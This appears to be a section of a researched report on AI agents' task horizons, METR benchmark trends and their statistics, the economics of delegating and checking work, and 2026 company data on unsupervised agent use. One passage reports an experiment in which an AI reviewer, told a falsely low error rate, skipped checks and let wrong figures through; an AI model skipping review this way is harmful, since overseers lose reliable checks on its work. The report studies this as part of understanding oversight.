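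Reasoning models are a better candidate for a threshold. The leading horizon rose only from GPT-4's 4 minutes to GPT-4o's 6 in more than a year, then grew sixfold in seven months with o1-preview and o1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write out long chains of thought as o1 did, reached 11 minutes in June 2024. An updated version reached 20 minutes in October, about the same as o1-preview, so models also improved without that kind of reasoning that year.

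In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the suite METR was using then. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

November 2025, which many programmers remember as a turning point, looks unremarkable in METR's data. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the leading horizon grew by half in three and a half months, roughly what a seven-month doubling time predicts. At the faster pace METR had measured since 2024, Opus 4.5 would have reached more than eight hours. The version 1.0 suite shows a larger increase, with the 50% horizon doubling from 2 hours 18 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, but both models have an 80% horizon of 27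 minutes on that suite. GPT-5's figure also lies well inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, so METR's data can't establish with confidence that the later model was better.

A larger increase came in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 more than doubled Opus 4.5's figure from two and a half months earlier. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

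This step depends heavily on a few tasks. About 15 percent of METR's suite is public, and removing those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a far bigger drop than for other models. Most of the difference comes from five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. It passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, since the model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Even if the scores are legitimate, the step came after many programmers had already changed their minds about agents.

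### A steeper line since 2024

The trend across models is more informative than any single model's result. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table compares this estimate with later ones and converts each to growth per year.

| Period or date | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
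| 2019 to early 2025 | 1.0 | about 7 months | about 3.5 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Reported on 20 November 2026 | New, harder tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that month. The line had steepened by 2024 or 2025, and these figures show no clear further change, although they can't be compared exactly because the tasks differ. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could suggest that progress sped up during 2026, but METR had already reported a doubling time of 89 days, less than three months, in January.

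Part of the steepening comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The change of suite alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. But the trend also steepened under version 1.0, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

This is a break in the trend but not a sudden jump, because no single model was far above the trend line. If GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes had doubled every seven months, the leading model would have reached about two hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, about a year and a half ahead of that pace. That lead built up over three years and is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a "moderate" discontinuity.

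The bend coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which supports the explanation that new training methods caused much of the acceleration. The research group Epoch AI tested several measures of AI progress and found acceleration on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change there.

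If reinforcement learning caused the bend, the faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. While that share is small, a company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total spending. Kinniment and colleagues' figure shows no sign of the slowdown by November 2026.

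Progress may have sped up a second time in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that its models' capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research on AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

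### Problems with the statistics

METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at UC Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, which converts human time into difficulty:

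$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $\alpha$ is the model's ability. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do METR's three-minute tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do its 25-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

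The leading models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024. A small gain in ability could have moved a model's true horizon most of the way across it, producing an apparent leap like those in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. METR's published figures largely avoid this because they come from a straight-line formula, which can't represent a flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons. For models in that range, METR's chart therefore tracks ability better than it tracks task length in minutes, and the steepening since 2024 is hard to attribute to a quirk of the time scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

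For the strongest models, the shape of the curve also means that better results on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. METR's formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and push the 50% point outwards. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves give recent models 50% horizons up to 35 percent lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a similar analysis of mathematical programming problems, found that a different curve ranked models in much the same way. The paper treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that don't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down.

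The test suite also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that version 1.0 had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By METR's analysis, such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

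Errors of this kind affect the measured horizons more than the doubling time. If every task took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts, small samples and estimated lengths. Counting people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

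An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, recent models' horizons would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than measured. Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect. Kwa reports that a colleague warned that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 for this reason.

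### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Cotra doubted that writing longer tasks would keep working. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the last. A month-long software project usually splits into parts, and a year-long one nearly always does. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of agents might be able to keep making progress on a project of any length, so a one-year horizon would mean little more than an 80-hour one. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

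The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. This is close to Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours and far below the 100 hours she guessed after seeing Opus 4.6, but that guess was for tasks like METR's older, easier ones. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation.

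Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

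Models are nevertheless improving at designing tests. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is evidently below the level at which models would be useful to METR's own staff. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to tell whether models improved steadily or suddenly, and they may have been getting better for some time before any of their designs came near the bar.

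## Why small gains in reliability can change what is worth delegating

An agent that gets each step right slightly more often can finish much longer tasks. Whether a task is worth delegating also depends on how much effort the person must spend writing the request, checking the result and redoing the work if it is wrong.

### From step accuracy to task length

Step accuracy is the probability that a model gets a single step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, relate it to task length using two simplifying assumptions. Step accuracy $p$ stays the same throughout the task, whatever has happened so far, and the model never corrects a mistake. As with exact-match scoring, the model then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the length $H$ that it completes with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

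$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 | none |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, $-\ln p$ is almost equal to the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent extends the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 138. But requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 makes the acceptable tasks about 69 times shorter, so a model that gets 99.9 percent of its steps right can be trusted with only about ten steps.

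Sinha and colleagues point out that this can make progress look slower than it is. For the task length a model completes half the time to double five times, from one step to 32, its accuracy per step has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and then 98. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2. Scores on a benchmark of short questions would rise more and more slowly while task length kept doubling, as it has in METR's data.

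### Adding numbers over and over

Real models aren't equally accurate at every step, as Sinha and colleagues found with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, only repeating a known procedure many times.

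The study tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that implies an average step accuracy of about 95 percent at most, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first step. Larger models completed many more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, although most of the seven were equally accurate on a single step.

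To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text consistently with what came before, so a list of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone did little harm, but earlier errors still lowered accuracy.

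Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The training may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern, but the software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which could have had the same effect. Telling models to recheck their previous totals helped much less. Some ran out of room in the prompt sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking.

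Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would be enough to explain a fivefold difference in length.

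Adding numbers differs greatly from fixing software, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one good plan. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on more realistic tests, and judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA and 48 percent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that the wrong steps in such runs are hard to identify objectively.

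The formula's general shape has also fitted other data fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three kinds of curve on 10,664 runs. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate followed a threshold or cliff curve, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length. A cliff is worse for users because they can't predict it from good results on shorter tasks.

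### A half-life for agents

It is hard to count the steps in real work, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured tasks by time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

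Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord's evidence came from METR's first results. His curve fitted them about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32 percent as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 percent, which was within the margin of error. The curve also puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would need about four more years to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 99 percent of the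 time. Ord had not run a formal statistical comparison, and did not know whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

Other figures fitted a constant failure rate less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate implies about three times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was about tenfold. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20 percent.

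In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the scale. If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Suppose an agent has a five-hour horizon. Its chance of success on a ten-hour task is 25 percent if $k$ is 1 and 35 percent if $k$ is 0.6. But its 99% horizon is about four minutes if $k$ is 1 and only 15 seconds if $k$ is 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than this one, and Ord gives an example in which METR's curve makes the 99% horizon 20 times longer. He therefore considers such horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful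 work requires that level of reliability.

The statistician Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It succeeds on 72 percent of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on 4 percent of ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25 percent, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

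Zhao also tested whether the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task, which must be true if these curves are to be read as a failure rate over time. Starting with a number, the model repeatedly multiplied by one listed value and added another. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. Further experiments suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop on 96-step tasks. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, but the results give a reason to doubt that a long task is just a short one with more steps added at the end.

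### What checking and recovery change

Both the step formula and the half-life treat the first mistake as fatal, although agents can often repair their mistakes. To see how much this matters, take an invented agent with a step accuracy of 95 percent. Without recovery, it has even odds of completing about 14 steps. Now suppose that tests catch 80 percent of its mistakes and that it gets one more attempt each time, also with a 95 percent chance of success. The chance of getting past a step becomes

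$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$$

and the 50 percent length rises to 57 steps. If the tests catch 90 percent of mistakes, it rises to 95 steps. The model is no better at any single attempt, so better tests can lengthen the tasks it completes as much as a better model can.

Models have also become better at recovering from mistakes in practice. METR's researchers compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. This makes it harder to infer a model's accuracy at each step from the length of the tasks it can complete, since it could complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or by fixing more of them.

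A checkpoint can also stop earlier work from affecting later steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. But in real work someone or something has to verify that intermediate value, so dividing a job into short pieces makes the agent more reliable but gives the person more to check.

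### The break-even point for delegation

Suppose that writing the request and reviewing the result take a fraction $r$ of the time a person would need to do the job alone. The agent succeeds with probability $q$, the person recognises every failure, and redoes each failed job by hand. Measured in units of the time the job takes by hand, the expected cost of delegating is

$$r + (1 - q)$$

This is less than 1 exactly when $q > r$. If asking and reviewing take a quarter as long as doing the task yourself, delegation saves time once the agent succeeds in more than a quarter of attempts.

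In a hypothetical example, a person needs two hours to do a job, or 30 minutes to ask an agent to do it and review its work. The agent needs 20 steps, and any mistake spoils the result.

| Step accuracy | Whole job right | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 135 minutes |
| 92% | 19% | 127 minutes |
| 94% | 29% | 115 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 85 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 52 minutes |

As reliability rises from 92 to 94 percent, delegating this job goes from wasting seven minutes to saving five. The time saved changes smoothly, but a person who wants to save time should switch from never delegating it to always delegating it.

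OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows a real crossing of this kind. Professionals in 44 occupations compared models' work with work by experts. On 220 of the tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average and a reviewer 109, so $r$ was about 27 percent. The researchers estimated how much faster an expert would be if they tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the job by hand whenever the model's version was no better than an expert's.

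| Model | Model's work rated better | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

OpenAI's models had improved at these tasks roughly linearly over time, but using them went from a loss to a small gain. The calculation probably understates the benefit, because experts would not redo every piece of work slightly worse than their own. But it also ignores the cost of serious mistakes and uses grading time as a stand-in for review time.

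The difference grows if the worker tries again after a failure instead of doing the task by hand. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who keeps prompting and checking until the AI succeeds, at an expected cost of $r/q$. The break-even point is still $q = r$, but costs change faster near it. With repeated tries, Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o falls to 0.46 times the speed of working alone, and their estimate for GPT-5 rises to 1.39 times.

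Failures that the reviewer misses can greatly raise the success rate needed to break even. Suppose, in another invented case, that $r$ is 25 percent, the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs ten times as much as the job. Delegation is then worthwhile only if the agent succeeds about 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the reviewer caught every failure. This is one reason to expect people to delegate work first where mistakes are easy to spot and do little damage.

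### When to stop checking

Once an agent is fairly reliable, reviewing becomes the main cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even a perfect model with GPT-5's speed would make the GDPval experts only 3.56 times faster if they continued to review everything. Greater savings require people to review less, which brings a second threshold. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

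$$\frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error, $R$ is the time to repair one before it does harm, and $c$ is the cost of missing it. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it costs ten hours, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. If a missed error costs only one hour, it is 10 percent. The same agent could be reliable enough to leave unchecked on the second job but not on the first. The user also has to know the error rate, and Lijo estimates that establishing a rate below 0.85 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 352 checked drafts without an error.

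Lijo tried this on an AI reviewer that could check up to nine items in a short financial brief. The costs in its prompt made a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. When told the rate was 2 percent, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. It checked everything about half the time when told 5 percent, and always did when told 10 percent or more. When it was told 3 percent but the true rate was 30 percent, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. An AI given explicit costs may not behave like a person, but the test shows that a mistaken belief about reliability can remove oversight just as a real improvement can.

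Demirer and colleagues show how a similar switch can happen inside a single job. In their example, the job has an easy step and a hard step, and the AI's quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the worker does both steps by hand. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and the worker checks it. Above that, the AI does both steps and the worker checks only the final result. It would still be better to do the hard step by hand if it needed a separate check, but one check now covers both steps. A slightly better model can therefore lead a worker to delegate a much longer stretch of work.

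### Why everyone doesn't switch at once

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a job by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing, and an arbitrarily small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can flip it. The point where it flips varies between workers, partly because some are better at finding and correcting the AI's mistakes.

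Tasks also differ. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of less than two hours and that results varied greatly between occupations. Review takes a smaller share of the time in work such as programming, where tests can do much of the checking.

Many abrupt decisions can therefore add up to gradual adoption. If break-even points are spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent across all the jobs people might delegate, raising the success rate from 40 to 50 percent raises the share of jobs worth delegating from 37.5 to 50 percent, and every further ten points adds the same amount. But if all the break-even points lie between 40 and 50 percent, the same improvement makes every job worth delegating when none was before. An abrupt change across a whole profession requires either similar break-even points or something else that makes people switch together, such as a price cut or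 widespread enthusiastic reports.

Programmers may have had similar break-even points in late 2025, since many of them use the same tools and can run tests. Delegation saves no time at break-even, so someone who switched at that point would have little reason to be excited. Many programmers expressed astonishment, which suggests that agents were already well past break-even by the time those programmers gave them serious work.

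## How much agents do without supervision in 2026

An agent can save someone time and still need correcting several times a day. The best evidence on how often people can leave agents unsupervised comes from AI companies, some of which published figures in 2026 on how their own staff use agents. These staff know the models well and work mostly in software, so agents probably do less unsupervised work almost everywhere else.

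### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks the company's researchers give them. The table shows the estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
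|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, explains the basic method. An AI system, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This may have raised the success rates, because tasks with a clear outcome often come with tests, and agents do best on those. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

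The 46 percent excludes tasks in which the agent succeeded only after a researcher stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in March, when agents finished 13 percent of such tasks alone, they would have finished more than 26 percent with or without help.

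OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone finished fewer than half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group. Both can be true because OpenAI's definition includes human direction and sets no success rate.

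Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the other 75 percent of inference and serving tasks as failures, but these would include any task that succeeded after a person helped.

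### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents themselves. The overall success rate is an average over types of task:

$$q = \sum_k w_k q_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of tasks of type $k$, and $q_k$ is the success rate on that type. Suppose there were only two types, monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79 and 25 percent. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30 to 47 percent, even though the agents had not improved. OpenAI found some shift of this kind between January and August, when use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help grew notably.

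Researchers also gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, according to the September report. This would have lowered the success rate and hidden some of the agents' improvement. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can still differ a lot in difficulty. A clean comparison would give the March and October agents the same tasks.

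The amount of agent work has grown even faster than the success rate. In mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, though some of the increase came from more expensive models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few users seemed comfortable running many agents while most were more hesitant. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four for more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers.

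Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, equal to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day watching would have about ten seconds for each minute of agent activity, too little to follow the work step by step. Most supervision therefore has to consist of checking results and stepping in when something looks wrong.

OpenAI's researchers evidently value agents they still have to help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. In interviews, though, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

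### Who steers the code at Google

The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it does alone. AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which leaves about 12 percent that an agent made on its own.

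The two figures come from different dates and may cover different teams, but they don't conflict. A developer who tells an agent what to change and corrects it twice may not type any of the final code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found that AI was automating some components of AI research while people remained involved, and that research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

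Anthropic publishes a looser measure that includes supervised work. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

### How people supervise Claude Code

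In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the median turn, or stretch of uninterrupted work, lasted about 45 seconds. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months while the longest turns nearly doubled in length. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, the average user spent 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Most people apparently worked alongside the agent and only occasionally let it run for long.

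People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

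This doesn't prove that experience made people more trusting. Those who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts, who may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. They may also have been using a better model by their 750th session than at their 50th.

The most common reason people gave for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

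Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

That conclusion rests partly on comparing how people use agents with how agents perform on METR's benchmark, where mistakes have no real consequences. Part of the gap may therefore come from people's sensible caution about serious mistakes, and better models would reduce that caution only slowly.

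Other businesses let agents do less on their own. Towards AI summarises research in which 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent took four or fewer. Short runs suit imperfect agents because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time.

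### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

These figures suggest much shorter task lengths than METR's benchmark does. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam measured the gap in November 2026, two months after expressing scepticism about AI improving itself in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time in internal work at OpenAI and Google, then compared his estimates with three other figures. Two extrapolate METR's time horizons using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

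| Estimate of task length at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR extrapolation for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR extrapolation for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last extrapolation is 26.7 hours, which implies internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did.

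Twelve minutes is consistent with OpenAI's results, even though the agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to the two October success rates, with each placed at the geometric midpoint of its band, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, roughly an eighth as long.

The choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look especially large. Even at 50%, METR's best result for public models on its new tasks is a horizon of 27 hours, about 12 times the one implied by OpenAI's data. Some of the gap exists because OpenAI counts a task as a failure when a researcher steps in to save time, even if the model might have succeeded, while nobody steps in during METR's tests.

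In an addendum, Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. That objection affects the multiples in the table but not the internal figures, which remain low.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he uses little or none of its data as a result. Claude's 26 percent share of research work measures something different, so it can't show whether Anthropic is far ahead.

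The last objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as finding a bug that isn't there. This could matter a great deal when the bar is an 80 percent success rate. If 15 percent of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short at any task length. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because a person has usually completed them. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI or Google, so it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

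### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

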